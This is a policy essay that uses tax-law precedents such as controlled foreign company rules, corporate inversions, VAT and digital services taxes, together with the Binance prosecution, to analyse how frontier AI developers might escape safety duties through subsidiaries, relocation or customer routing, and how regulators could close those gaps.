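The clause also applies if the company hires a lenient tester in B. This weakens the duty in practice, so the regulator can demand a proper test. An honest laboratory that goes abroad to run an experiment forbidden in A is protected if it meets an equivalent duty there and reports everything it finds. If B has no equivalent duty, the laboratory should ask for a ruling first, and it has a good argument that its main purpose was to learn about the danger.

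Tests of purpose and real activity are a weaker safeguard for AI than for tax because disputes over them can take years. Liberty Global sold its Belgian subsidiary in 2018 and was still in court over the sale in August 2026. A tax authority can recover money after such a delay, but nobody can recall model weights that the public has downloaded. A safety regulator would therefore need the power to require safety tests before release, even while a dispute is in court.

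The clause also misses companies that never avoided anything. If the A-B-C company had trained all its models in B since before A passed its law, it could truthfully say that the law had nothing to do with the choice. The regulator might reply that each new training run is a fresh decision, but the company would have a strong argument that it was only continuing as before. The risk to the public is the same as if the company had moved its training to B to avoid the law. To cover such a company, A needs a duty that applies to the parent regardless of motive.

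## Rules that look through subsidiaries to the parent company

A look-through rule ignores a separate legal entity and attributes its income, conduct or status to whoever controls it, usually regardless of why the entity exists. The best-known example in tax law is the controlled foreign company (CFC) rule, which makes a parent company pay tax at home on certain profits of its foreign subsidiaries. The United States adopted the first one in 1962, and Germany, Canada and Japan followed in the 1970s. *Design and Consequences of CFC and GILTI Rules* (Overesch, Schindler and Wamser, 2024) counts 64 countries with such a rule in 2020, twice as many as in 2001.

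### How the rule works

Suppose the A-B-C company's subsidiary in B earns 100 in royalties and pays 5 in tax there. Country A taxes companies at 25 per cent but exempts foreign profits, so the group keeps 95. If A adopts a controlled foreign company rule, it adds the 100 to the parent's taxable income and charges 25, minus a credit for the 5 paid in B. The parent owes A 20, and the group pays 25 in total, as if the parent had earned the royalties itself. The parent owes this even if the subsidiary never sends it any money.

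The rule usually applies only if the parent controls the subsidiary, the subsidiary pays little tax, and the income is passive, such as interest or royalties. The EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 defines the first two conditions. Control means more than 50 per cent of the votes, the capital or the rights to profit, including stakes held indirectly or through associated companies. Low tax means less than half of what the parent's country would have charged, which in this example is 12.5. Other countries set different thresholds. Germany used a fixed rate of 25 per cent until 2023 and has used 15 per cent since.

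Most countries tax the parent in proportion to its stake. If the parent owned 80 per cent of the subsidiary, A would add 80 to the parent's income and collect 16 in tax.

These rules usually exempt active income from making or selling things, because governments accept that a company with a factory abroad should be able to compete there on local terms. The directive also exempts European subsidiaries whose substantive activity is supported by staff, equipment, assets and premises. Governments may excuse subsidiaries that have small profits, or whose passive income is no more than a third of their total income.

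EU countries can instead choose a version that suits AI better. It taxes the parent on income from "non-genuine" arrangements, where the subsidiary would not own its assets or bear its risks without the important work done by people at the parent. The subsidiary in B would pass a test of premises and equipment, but it has its weights only because engineers in A wrote the training code. A test based on who did that work would attribute the model to the parent. The directive's version, however, also requires that the essential purpose of the arrangement was to gain a tax advantage.

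### How the American rule lost its force

In January 1997 the United States began letting companies choose how American tax law would classify many of their foreign subsidiaries, in order to simplify paperwork. As projectfinance.law's *IRS Moves To Limit Certain Foreign Tax Planning* explains, a parent could tick a box on a form to turn a subsidiary into a "disregarded entity", which does not exist for American tax purposes.

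Suppose an American parent owns a European company taxed at 30 per cent, which in turn owns a company in Bermuda. The Bermuda company lends money to its European owner and collects 100 in interest. The European company deducts the interest and saves 30 in tax, and Bermuda doesn't tax the interest. Under the old American rule, the parent would have owed American tax on the interest as passive income, so the arrangement would have been pointless. Once the parent ticks the box, American law treats the Bermuda company as a branch of the European one. A company can't pay interest to itself, so there is no passive income for the United States to tax. European law still treats them as two companies, so the European company keeps its deduction.

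The American tax authority noticed this almost immediately and tried to stop it in early 1998, but withdrew the attempt within months. In 2006 Congress wrote a similar exemption into the tax code. Overesch and colleagues describe a study that matched American multinationals with similar European ones from 1995 to 2003 and found that the original change reduced the American companies' effective tax rates by four to six percentage points relative to the European companies' rates.

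Much of the lost tax would have gone to other countries, which helps explain why the United States put up with the loss. The review also cites a theoretical paper by Haufler, Mardan and Schindler, who suggest that a government may leave such a gap open if it cares enough about its own multinationals' profits. Similarly, in AI, country A might pass a strict duty for whole corporate groups, then let its developers declare on a form that a laboratory in country B is an independent research partner.

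In 2017 Congress added a second look-through tax, on "global intangible low-taxed income". It applied to foreign profits above a 10 per cent return on physical assets, whether the income was active or passive. As enacted, the tax pooled a group's income from all foreign countries. If one subsidiary earned 100 tax-free in a haven and another earned 100 taxed at 27 per cent, the parent could owe nothing extra, because the average rate was high enough.

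Overesch and colleagues conclude that this tax seems to have done little to reduce profit shifting. Gidron and colleagues found that American multinationals shifted a smaller share of their profits after 2018, but the same law also cut the US tax rate. A safety duty should avoid pooling in any case, because testing nine models carefully doesn't make the tenth safe.

### How companies respond

Germany's central bank collects unusually detailed data on German companies' foreign subsidiaries. Ruf and Weichenrieder (2012), in *The Taxation of Passive Foreign Investment*, used the data for 1996 to 2006 to study where companies kept bonds, shares and similar assets. They compared countries with tax rates low enough to trigger the German rule to higher-tax countries, controlling for the tax rate itself, the parent company, and each country's size, wealth and corruption.

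Subsidiaries in the low-tax countries held far fewer passive assets. Ruf and Weichenrieder put the reduction at 77 per cent, but they read a coefficient of −0.771 from a logarithmic model directly as a percentage. The exact conversion is 1 − e^−0.771, or about 54 per cent. The effect is still large, but the estimate relies mainly on comparing countries, such as the Cayman Islands and France, that differ in many ways besides tax. Even with the rule in place, German companies outside banking and insurance held €1.6 billion of passive assets in the Cayman Islands in 2006, compared with €67 million of fixed investment and intangible assets.

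*Taxing multinationals beyond borders* (Clifford, 2017) has a stronger design. It covers the rules of 22 countries and uses tax reforms as natural experiments. In 2012, for example, Finland cut its corporate tax rate to 24.5 per cent, just below Germany's 25 per cent threshold. This brought Finnish subsidiaries of German parents under the German rule, while Finnish subsidiaries of British parents had no such change and could serve as a comparison. Across many such changes, a subsidiary's financial profit fell by about 14 per cent when it came under a rule.

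Much of this profit reappeared elsewhere in the same group, in countries with tax rates above the threshold. Companies also opened more new subsidiaries just above the threshold and fewer just below it. Clifford estimates that the country enforcing the rule received roughly half of the resulting increase in tax revenue. But a 2023 study by Hansen, Merlo and Wamser, as summarised by Overesch and colleagues, found that profits moved to other foreign subsidiaries and not to the parent. The evidence is therefore good that these rules push profits out of the countries they target, but mixed on whether the profits go to the parent company's country.

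If country A applied its safety duty only to subsidiaries in a list of permissive jurisdictions, developers would probably train in the most lenient country not on the list, so the duty should cover subsidiaries everywhere. Country A could still offer a safety version of the tax credit by accepting equivalent tests the subsidiary had already done under another country's law and requiring only what was missing.

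These rules may also reduce real investment. Egger and Wamser found in 2015 that German subsidiaries under the rule had about 64 per cent less in fixed assets. Hansen and colleagues, however, found lower employment but no effect on fixed assets. A group-wide safety duty could likewise discourage harmless work in B, especially if it applied to every small model.

After the *Cadbury Schweppes* ruling in 2006, EU countries with controlled foreign company rules had to exempt European subsidiaries that did genuine business. Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, compared multinationals from those countries with multinationals from EU countries that had no such rules. They found that the companies affected by the ruling increased the share of their new subsidiaries placed in low-tax countries by 28 per cent.

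Gschossmann and Pfrang also studied the 2016 directive, which brought both the rule and the exemption to countries that had neither. Affected companies spent more on staff in their low-tax subsidiaries and less on staff in high-tax countries, but did not invest more in the low-tax subsidiaries. This supports the worry that a substance test can send jobs abroad. Companies can sometimes pass the test by moving even less. Overesch and colleagues mention a Luxembourg fund company with a Swedish parent, which satisfied Sweden's highest administrative court in 2020 with an outside trustee and regular board meetings on site.

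### Moving the parent

Controlled foreign company rules apply to a parent company's foreign subsidiaries, so a group can escape them by placing a new parent in another country above the existing one. A 2011 study by Voget, covered by the same review, compared 140 multinationals that moved their headquarters with 1,943 that didn't. It found that countries without these rules were more likely to attract headquarters.

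In a corporate inversion, an American company becomes the subsidiary of a new foreign parent, and its shareholders exchange their shares for the parent's. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle 2021) describes a first wave around 2000 that included Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand. Many of the new parents were in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, but the companies typically kept their headquarters in the United States and moved little real activity. The group could then put new foreign businesses directly under the foreign parent, out of reach of American tax. The parent could also lend money to the American company, which deducted the interest from its taxable profit.

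Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, which depends on how much of the new parent the American company's former shareholders own:

- At 80 per cent or more, American law treats the new parent as an American company.
- From 60 per cent to just under 80 per cent, the parent counts as foreign, but the group can't use certain credits and losses to reduce the tax on moving assets out.
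- Below 60 per cent, the section doesn't apply.

A group was exempt if it had substantial business activity in the new parent's country. The Treasury at one point required 10 per cent of the group's worldwide activity to be there, and companies including the insurer Aon used this exemption to move to Britain. In 2012 the Treasury raised the requirement to 25 per cent, which largely closed that route.

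Merging with a smaller foreign company still worked. An American company needs a partner worth more than a quarter of its own value to get its shareholders below 80 per cent of the combined company, and more than about two-thirds to get them below 60 per cent. When the manufacturer Eaton merged with Cooper, an Irish company, in 2012, Eaton's shareholders expected to own 73 per cent. Eaton expected the merger to save $165 million in tax in 2016.

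In November 2015 the American drug maker Pfizer agreed to merge with Allergan, which was based in Ireland. The companies structured the deal to keep Pfizer's shareholders below 60 per cent ownership of the combined company. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury issued regulations that disregarded shares a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. Allergan had grown through such purchases, so it counted as a smaller company under the ownership test.

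In a simplified example, an American company worth 100 merges with a foreign one worth 80, and the American company's shareholders get 56 per cent of the combined company. If the Treasury disregards 40 of the foreign company's value because it came from recent purchases of American companies, their share counts as 71 per cent.

Pfizer and Allergan ended the merger two days after the Treasury acted. Pfizer (2016) attributed the decision to that action. Bloomberg Law's *Pfizer, Allergan $160 Billion Merger Killed by U.S. Tax Rules* (2016) reports that Pfizer agreed to pay Allergan $150 million for its expenses.

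Irish acquisitions of American businesses fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. Most of this decline came before Congress cut the corporate tax rate in December 2017, so the lower rate is unlikely to be the main cause. A few huge mergers can distort annual totals, but Marples and Gravelle also consider the Treasury's regulations an important factor. Even so, the decline came twelve years after Congress enacted section 7874, and after several rounds of regulations.

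The 2016 EU directive also requires member states to impose an exit tax on a company that moves its residence or certain assets abroad. The company pays tax on the gains that built up before the move, as if it had sold the assets.

### Control and guarantees

American banks avoided some rules on swaps without moving a parent company or selling a subsidiary. Swaps are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. Congress tightened the rules on them in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. According to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*, the swaps regulator announced in 2013 that foreign affiliates would face less scrutiny if their parents did not guarantee their trades. Banks began removing the guarantees. Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, reports that hundreds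 of billions of dollars of trades seemed to vanish from the market data.

The industry group ISDA replied that many foreign clients preferred to trade under their own country's rules, and that the trades described in its *Summer Reading* (2015) were still regulated locally. The point about clients is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Americans were still exposed to the losses. Critics pointed to the insurer AIG, which the US government had rescued in 2008 after huge losses at a London unit. In October 2016 the regulator proposed a rule to close the gap, but had not finalised it when the administration changed.

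The banks still controlled their affiliates after removing the guarantees. A safety duty that applied only when an AI developer guaranteed its subsidiary's debts or signed the subsidiary's cloud contract would be just as easy to avoid.

### Regulating the whole developer

Country A could instead make a parent company responsible for every frontier model that its group trains, uses or tests, wherever the work happens. The A-B-C company's parent would have to report a large training run in B as if it had happened in A, and assess the risks of a model that only researchers in B use. This would cover the internal deployment that market-based laws probably miss, because these duties wouldn't depend on a sale. The subsidiary's test results would count as the parent's knowledge, so keeping them on a server in B would not excuse the parent from reporting them.

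B's government might keep A's inspectors out or forbid the subsidiary to share its records. Without those records, a tax authority can still estimate the subsidiary's income and bill the parent, but a safety regulator can't estimate the results of a test nobody has run. A could require the parent to secure access to the records before it sends its code to B. If B won't allow this, the parent can train the model somewhere else.

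In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also propose regulating developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample law covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and leave open how strict the duties should be.

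One of their arguments is that models change too quickly to be a good basis for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly below the compute threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed the same year. An entity-based law would cover a small model like this because of who made it. Some risks also don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or two models might be more dangerous together than either is alone.

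Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report at regular intervals on dangerous new abilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying. The law would then not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. For the A-B-C company, the reports would cover an unreleased model in B, provided the law treats the group as one developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text doesn't say that spending by companies in the same group is added together. A group that spends $3.6 billion could therefore divide the work among four companies that spend $900 million each, all below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this and reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with it. Banking law has tests for common control, for example, and courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners. There are also so few frontier developers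 that such a scheme would be obvious.

Piercing the corporate veil usually takes a lawsuit, and a training run might end before the lawsuit does. It would be better for the statute to add up spending across the corporate group, including foreign subsidiaries, as SB 53 does with revenue. Payments between companies in the group should cancel out, as they do in consolidated accounts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend much less. They concede that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary for the companies at the frontier. A developer in B with no connection to A would also be outside the law, however much it spent.

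### An ownership rule for customers

Anthropic already looks through subsidiaries when deciding whom to serve. Its terms had barred use in certain places, including China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first American AI company to limit sales to China in this way.

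Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary falls within this ban, but OpenAI and Google were selling to it ten months later, according to the Financial Times investigation that Constantin reported. So a customer that one company turns away can buy from its competitors. A law that applied to every seller in A would stop the customer from switching to another seller there.

It is hard to tell how well the restriction works. If the White House's unproven accusation against Moonshot is true, a Chinese company got access to an Anthropic model despite the restriction. An ownership check can stop a subsidiary that applies under its own name, but not one that uses a false name or buys access through an unrelated reseller.

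### Joint ventures, minority stakes and licences

Suppose the A-B-C company's parent sells half of its subsidiary to an investment fund in B. The parent now owns exactly 50 per cent, so a rule that requires more than 50 per cent ownership no longer applies. Anthropic's terms offer one solution. They exclude customers whose ownership structure puts them under control from a barred region, and give majority ownership as one example. Country A could similarly combine a fixed percentage with a broader test of control that joint control would satisfy.

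Tax law would attribute half of the joint venture's income to the parent, but a safety test can't be divided that way, so the parent should owe the full duty. The parent can't force the fund in B to allow the tests, but it can withhold its code, weights and engineers until the fund agrees. A should therefore make those contributions conditional on the joint venture accepting the tests.

These rules are harder to apply when ownership is split into smaller stakes. Five companies in A might each own 20 per cent of a laboratory in B, so that none of them controls it. American tax law adds together the stakes of all American shareholders who own at least 10 per cent, and treats the foreign company as controlled if together they own a majority. That works for tax because each shareholder can pay its own share, but a pension fund with 20 per cent of an AI laboratory can't test a model or order anyone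 else to do it.

Practical power is a better guide to control than the size of the stake. In *Deans Knight*, Matco held only 35 per cent of the votes, but its contract let it block almost everything the company might do. An AI developer could get similar power over a laboratory by supplying all its compute or reserving the right to veto releases. A rule could presume that a developer controls any laboratory that depends on it in this way, unless the developer proves otherwise. Such a rule would pose little risk to ordinary investors.

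A rule that looks through subsidiaries also has to specify how to count ownership through a chain of companies. If the parent owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the laboratory, the parent's economic share is only 36 per cent, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A rule that applies to majority-owned laboratories would therefore cover this one if it counted voting control, but not if it multiplied the percentages.

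The parent could also avoid ownership altogether by licensing its training code and an early model to an independent company in B, which would train the next version and pay the parent a share of its revenue. If engineers in A still direct the training, A can attribute the model to the parent, applying the same principle as the EU's test of who does the important work. But if the company in B has its own engineers and makes its own decisions, A has no good reason to treat it as part of the group.

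In that case, A can regulate the licence itself. It could require the parent to test the model before handing it over, and to make the licensee promise to test later versions too. The promise might be hard to enforce in B, but the parent could stop sending updates if the licensee broke it. A developer that really gives up control also takes a commercial risk, because the licensee may become a competitor.

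### When the parent leaves A

The company's shareholders could also set up a new holding company in B and exchange their shares for shares in it. The old parent in A would become a subsidiary, with the same managers and engineers in the same offices. If A's duty applied only to groups whose ultimate parent is in A, this share exchange would end the duty for the rest of the group.

An 80 per cent rule like the one in section 7874 would defeat this plan, since the same people would own the whole group before and after. A large developer would find it hard to avoid the rule by merging with a foreign company. If it were worth $400 billion, it would need a partner worth more than $100 billion to bring its old shareholders' stake in the merged group below 80 per cent, and more than $267 billion to bring it below 60 per cent. It might instead dilute their stake by selling new shares to investors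 in B, which a developer that needs a lot of money for chips might want to do anyway.

So A should look at more than ownership. Marples and Gravelle describe an American budget proposal for 2022 that would have treated a foreign parent as American if former American shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its management and control were in the United States. For AI, A could add a third test based on where the people who design and train the models work. To escape the duty, the company would then have to move its most valuable staff, which would cost far more than registering a holding company.

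An exit rule for safety should apply before the company leaves. Governments can let a company pay an exit tax in instalments, but once the weights have gone to a new owner in B, A may be unable to have them tested. A could require notice of any plan to transfer weights or control abroad, then delay the transfer until the company has finished its outstanding tests and handed over the results. The Treasury's regulations stopped the Pfizer merger so quickly partly because the deal hadn't closed.

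The owners, managers and engineers might all leave anyway. Country A would then have no parent company or staff to hold responsible. It could act only as a customer country, by barring the developer from selling there unless the developer met A's safety rules.

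## Rules that follow the customer

A developer can move its parent company, engineers and chips to country B, but it can't move its customers. Governments rely on the same fact when they tax consumption. Enache notes in *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?* that multinationals generally pay income tax where production occurs, which gives them some choice about where to pay. Value-added tax (VAT) on a sale to a consumer is instead destination-based, meaning that it depends on where the consumer is, regardless of where the supplier or its servers are.

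### A subscription sold from B to C

The seller adds VAT to its price and passes the tax on to the government. Businesses can usually deduct the VAT on their own purchases, so the final consumer bears the cost.

Suppose C is an EU country with a VAT rate of 20 per cent, and the A-B-C company's subsidiary in B sells a consumer in C a chatbot subscription for €20 a month before tax. The consumer pays €24 a month, of which C receives €4. These amounts would be the same if the company sold the subscription from A or from C itself.

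Income tax, by contrast, depends on where the company books its profit. If €8 of the €20 is profit, and C taxes profits at 25 per cent while B taxes them at 5 per cent, the company saves €1.60 a month by booking the profit in B instead of C.

The subsidiary has to find out where its customer is. For digital services under EU rules, the seller generally needs two pieces of evidence that agree. These can include the customer's billing address, IP address, bank location and SIM card country code. A customer in C who wanted to avoid the €4 might need a billing address and a bank card from B, which is a lot of trouble to save €4 a month. Business customers usually report the VAT themselves, so the foreign seller doesn't have to collect it.

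The subsidiary can pay without an office in the EU. It registers in one member state of its choice, files a single quarterly return for its sales to consumers across the EU, and pays the whole amount there. That state then sends C its share.

Tax authorities would struggle to pursue thousands of small foreign sellers one by one, so the EU also makes online marketplaces liable for some of the sales they arrange. VATupdate (2023) explains that the marketplace becomes the "deemed seller", which must declare and pay the VAT. App stores are usually liable in the same way when they sell digital services, so if the subsidiary sold its chatbot through one, the store would normally owe the €4. The EU is also tightening the rules for platforms that offer accommodation rentals and passenger transport, according to the Council of the EU.

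C could copy this for AI safety. If a cloud company in C resold the subsidiary's model, C could require the cloud company to show that the model had passed C's tests. The cloud company has an office, bank accounts and a reputation in C, so C could enforce this requirement even if the subsidiary ignored C's letters.

### What the EU collects

Sellers declared €38.8 billion of VAT through the EU's one-stop registration system in 2025, up 17 per cent from 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce*. Businesses established in the EU accounted for €27.9 billion, and imports of goods worth less than €150 for another €7.7 billion. The scheme for services from sellers with no establishment in the EU, which the subsidiary in B would use, brought in €3.2 billion.

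About 193,000 businesses had registered by the end of 2025. The figures for the other two schemes imply that only about 4,000 to 6,000 of these were in the scheme for foreign services, so sellers in that scheme declared an average of more than €500,000 each. The system therefore seems to reach some large foreign sellers. It is less clear how many small ones never register.

The European Commission's *Continued growth in revenue and registrations confirms success* (2025) calls the 2024 total a clear sign that the reforms are working. Enache makes a similar case, citing growth from €3 billion in 2015 to more than €33 billion in 2024. But the 2015 system covered only digital services, and the EU added goods and other services in 2021. Online shopping has also grown. A rise in declared tax doesn't show what share of the tax due sellers pay, because the total leaves out tax that sellers owe but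 don't declare.

Governments also lose VAT revenue in other ways. The Council of the EU cites estimates that carousel fraud costs between €12.5 billion and €32.8 billion a year. A trader buys goods from another member state without paying VAT, charges VAT when reselling them, and disappears with the money. The trader gains nothing by being based in a tax haven. So a destination-based rule can prevent avoidance by relocation and still lose a lot of revenue to evasion.

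### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Besides charging VAT, some governments wanted to tax the profits foreign technology companies made from their residents. Several introduced digital services taxes, which usually take a few per cent of a large company's local revenue from services such as online advertising and marketplaces. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide version in 2018, at 3 per cent, but couldn't get the unanimous support it needed. Ten European countries, counting Turkey, have since introduced their own, although Hungary has set its rate at zero.

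A company can't escape these taxes by moving its servers or its head office, because they depend on where its users are. But they are crude because they ignore costs. Enache, of the Tax Foundation, which opposes these taxes, gives the example of a company with €100 of revenue and €85 of costs. A 3 per cent tax on its revenue takes €3 of its €15 profit, or 20 per cent. If its profit were €5, the same tax would take 60 per cent. Companies can also pass the cost on, as Apple, Amazon and Google did with Britain's 2 per cent tax.

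Digital services taxes raise modest sums for the governments that levy them. Britain's raised £900 million in 2025, about 0.1 per cent of the government's total revenue. *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), by the American technology lobby CCIA, puts the 2025 total for Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria at about $3.6 billion.

They have nonetheless caused a long trade dispute, because most of the companies that pay are American. In October 2021, the United States and those five countries agreed to a truce. The Europeans would drop their taxes, and the United States would drop its tariff threats, once a global agreement moved some taxing rights to the countries where customers are. That agreement never came into effect, and the truce has lapsed, according to the Tax Foundation.

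The threats grew in 2026. In April President Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" over its tax, according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), a campaign group's defence of the tax. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that in June he promised an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said this would override existing trade deals.

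The EU was still arguing about its own version in November 2026. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that European Council president António Costa had proposed taxing companies with more than €750 million of global revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. The US State Department objected. Germany was open to the idea, while Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant, and any one of them could block it.

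American pressure had therefore failed to end most existing taxes, though it probably made a new one harder to agree on. Turkey cut its rate from 7.5 to 5 per cent in 2026 and plans to halve it in 2027, but it's unclear whether the threats were the reason.

Country C should expect similar trouble if it imposes safety duties on foreign developers. Applying the duties equally to local and foreign developers, as VAT applies to sellers, may not be enough to avoid it. Few countries have a frontier developer of their own, so a neutral compute threshold would still fall mostly on American and Chinese companies. Even VAT was among the foreign taxes that Trump called unfair in his 2025 trade plan.

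The US has also threatened to retaliate against regulation. In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its digital competition rules. The next day, Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Even if C's testing duty were even-handed, C might face the same response when it first fined somebody for breaking it.

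### Safety duties as the price of access

A jurisdiction can require any developer that sells there to test its model and hand over the results, wherever it trained the model. The EU AI Act already works broadly like this. A developer that refuses has to give up its customers in that jurisdiction.

This threat is stronger when the market is larger. Suppose C's tests cost $20 million and delay the model's release there by two months. In the earlier example, a two-month delay everywhere cost the company $100 million, so if C provides a fifth of its revenue, a delay in C alone costs about $20 million, and complying costs about $40 million in total. The company will comply for a market that brings in $500 million of profit, but not for one where the tests alone cost more than the profit it makes there.

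The rule also has a weakness, because the company can release the model on time everywhere else and make only C wait. C's customers then get a tested model, but the rest of the world has an untested one for two months, and people in C may still suffer if somebody elsewhere misuses it.

A large market can sometimes set the rules for everyone. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use this as an example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply the strictest country's standard everywhere because making several versions costs more.

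They doubt that it will happen with AI. They model regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, and companies respond by complying, evading or leaving the market. The government can then tolerate the evasion or enforce its rules more aggressively, for instance by extending them to conduct abroad. When many countries play at once, the result might be a workable patchwork of national rules, international harmonisation, one power's rules spreading everywhere, or separate national markets.

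Lancieri and colleagues expect what they call strategic fragmentation, in which countries insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where they benefit. They consider a global regime or a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term because governments now treat AI as a security and industrial policy issue. Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the academic version of their argument, describes a trade-off in which countries invite arbitrage if they tolerate different rules and risk splitting the market if they fight it.

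The same reasoning suggests that the United States can't impose its rules worldwide either. China already strictly controls foreign AI systems, and Lancieri and colleagues expect American deregulation to encourage it to continue. Their account of American policy is somewhat out of date because they wrote before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws, but neither law gives the United States more influence over China.

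Their pessimism seems justified for rules about how a product behaves, since a developer can easily switch on a filter for customers in C and leave it off for everyone else. Testing is harder to confine to one country. A developer that tests its model to satisfy C learns about dangers that the model poses wherever it is used, and if C publishes the results, other governments learn about them too. C can't force the developer to fix the model for customers in B, but a developer that fixed a known danger only for customers in C would have a hard time defending itself after an accident elsewhere.

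### When the customer is the wrong test

VAT depends only on who buys, so if nobody in C subscribes to the chatbot, C isn't owed any tax. A safety regulator also has to consider people who aren't customers, because a criminal in B might use the model to attack a hospital in C that has never dealt with the company. Banning the model in C might even make things worse, by leaving the attacker with a better model than the hospital's security staff could use.

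A model that the group uses only internally has no customer. C can partly deal with this by attaching conditions to the company as well as to the product. To sell any model in C, the A-B-C company would have to report on every frontier model the group runs, including an unreleased one in B. A company with a profitable chatbot in C would have a lot to lose by refusing. But other governments would see this as C regulating their laboratories, and the conditions would not affect a developer that sold nothing in C.

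Developers may also refuse to sell in C. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship. If a developer withholds a dangerous model because it can't pass C's tests, the rule has worked for C's own customers. But if it withholds a safe model because the rule is vague, people in C lose a useful service and gain nothing. C can reduce this risk by publishing its tests early and answering applications quickly.

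A developer that withdraws from C also has to actually stop serving customers there. Those customers can hide their location with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country, or buy through an affiliate in B. The danger is greater here than with VAT. Someone who lies about their location to avoid VAT saves a few euros, and the seller has little reason to help. But when customers get around C's block on a model, they get the model and the developer gets the revenue.

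Ansari adds that checking customers is harder for a company that sells access to a model than for one that rents out chips for training. The chip company has a few large customers with long contracts, so it can check each one. The company selling model access receives enormous numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Checking individual requests also intrudes more on people's privacy than checking who has rented a data centre.

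### How Binance kept its American customers

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American laws on money laundering, licensing and sanctions. The company admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, so they are unusually good evidence of how a provider can fake a withdrawal from a market.

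Binance launched in 2017 and soon had more customers in the United States than in any other country. Because it served them, it had to register with the US Treasury and run an effective anti-money-laundering programme, wherever it was based. It did neither, because it had decided that complying would limit its ability to attract and keep American users, according to the charging document quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023).

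In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans from its main exchange, and launched a separate one for them. It then worked to keep its most valuable American customers, the "VIPs", on the main exchange, because they traded so much that other customers could always find someone to trade with. Executives, including the founder, Changpeng Zhao, planned to contact the VIPs and help them open new accounts in the names of offshore entities. Employees also phoned VIPs and encouraged them to provide information suggesting that they were outside the United States.

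Smaller customers had little need for such help, because for years anyone could open an account with just an email address. Binance began asking all users for identification in August 2021, but let existing users who hadn't provided any continue trading until May 2022.

Between 2017 and 2022, American users brought Binance more than $1.6 billion in profit. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years, and Zhao resigned and pleaded guilty. On those figures alone, breaking the law would have been profitable on average if the chance of being caught was below about 37 per cent (1.6 ÷ 4.3). The true threshold may be higher, because American traders also made the exchange more attractive to other users.

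The Binance case shows that a country can enforce a customer-based rule against a company that operates from abroad, though it took the United States years. One deputy attorney general summarised the principle as "if you serve U.S. customers, you must obey U.S. law." Few countries could have made Binance pay so much, because few have as many valuable customers or as much power over the financial system.

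### Proving that a block works

If the A-B-C company told C that it would withdraw its newest model rather than test it, a notice on its website and a list of blocked internet addresses would prove very little about whether customers in C could still use the model. Binance publicly announced that it would block American customers but kept serving some of them.

C should begin with the largest accounts. The AI company could give the regulator a confidential list of its biggest customers in C before the block, then show what happened to each. If a bank in C closes its account and a new company in B with the same directors opens one the following week, the bank is probably still using the model. The AI company should have to establish where a business is registered, who owns it, and where the people using its account work.

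Each country's share of total use can also help show whether customers have really left. Suppose C accounts for 30 per cent of the model's use before the block, and B for 5 per cent. If the customers in C leave and nobody else changes their behaviour, B's share should rise to about 7 per cent (5 ÷ 70). If it rises to 30 per cent, many of them have probably just changed their address. The company can also compare the hours when B's accounts are busy with office hours in C, without reading anyone's conversations.

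For individuals, C could borrow the VAT rule and require two pieces of evidence that agree. At least one should be hard to fake, such as the country of the customer's bank, because a virtual private network can change an internet address in seconds. Existing customers should have to pass the same check by a fixed date, without the nine-month delay that Binance allowed.

The regulator should also test the block by having its staff in C try to buy access through a private network, a prepaid card and a reseller, and recording how often they succeed. No block will stop everybody, and a company fined for every leak would have good reason to hide leaks. So C could instead set a maximum success rate for these test purchases, and make it lowest for the most dangerous models. If the company's staff deliberately help even one customer get around the block, that should count as a violation.

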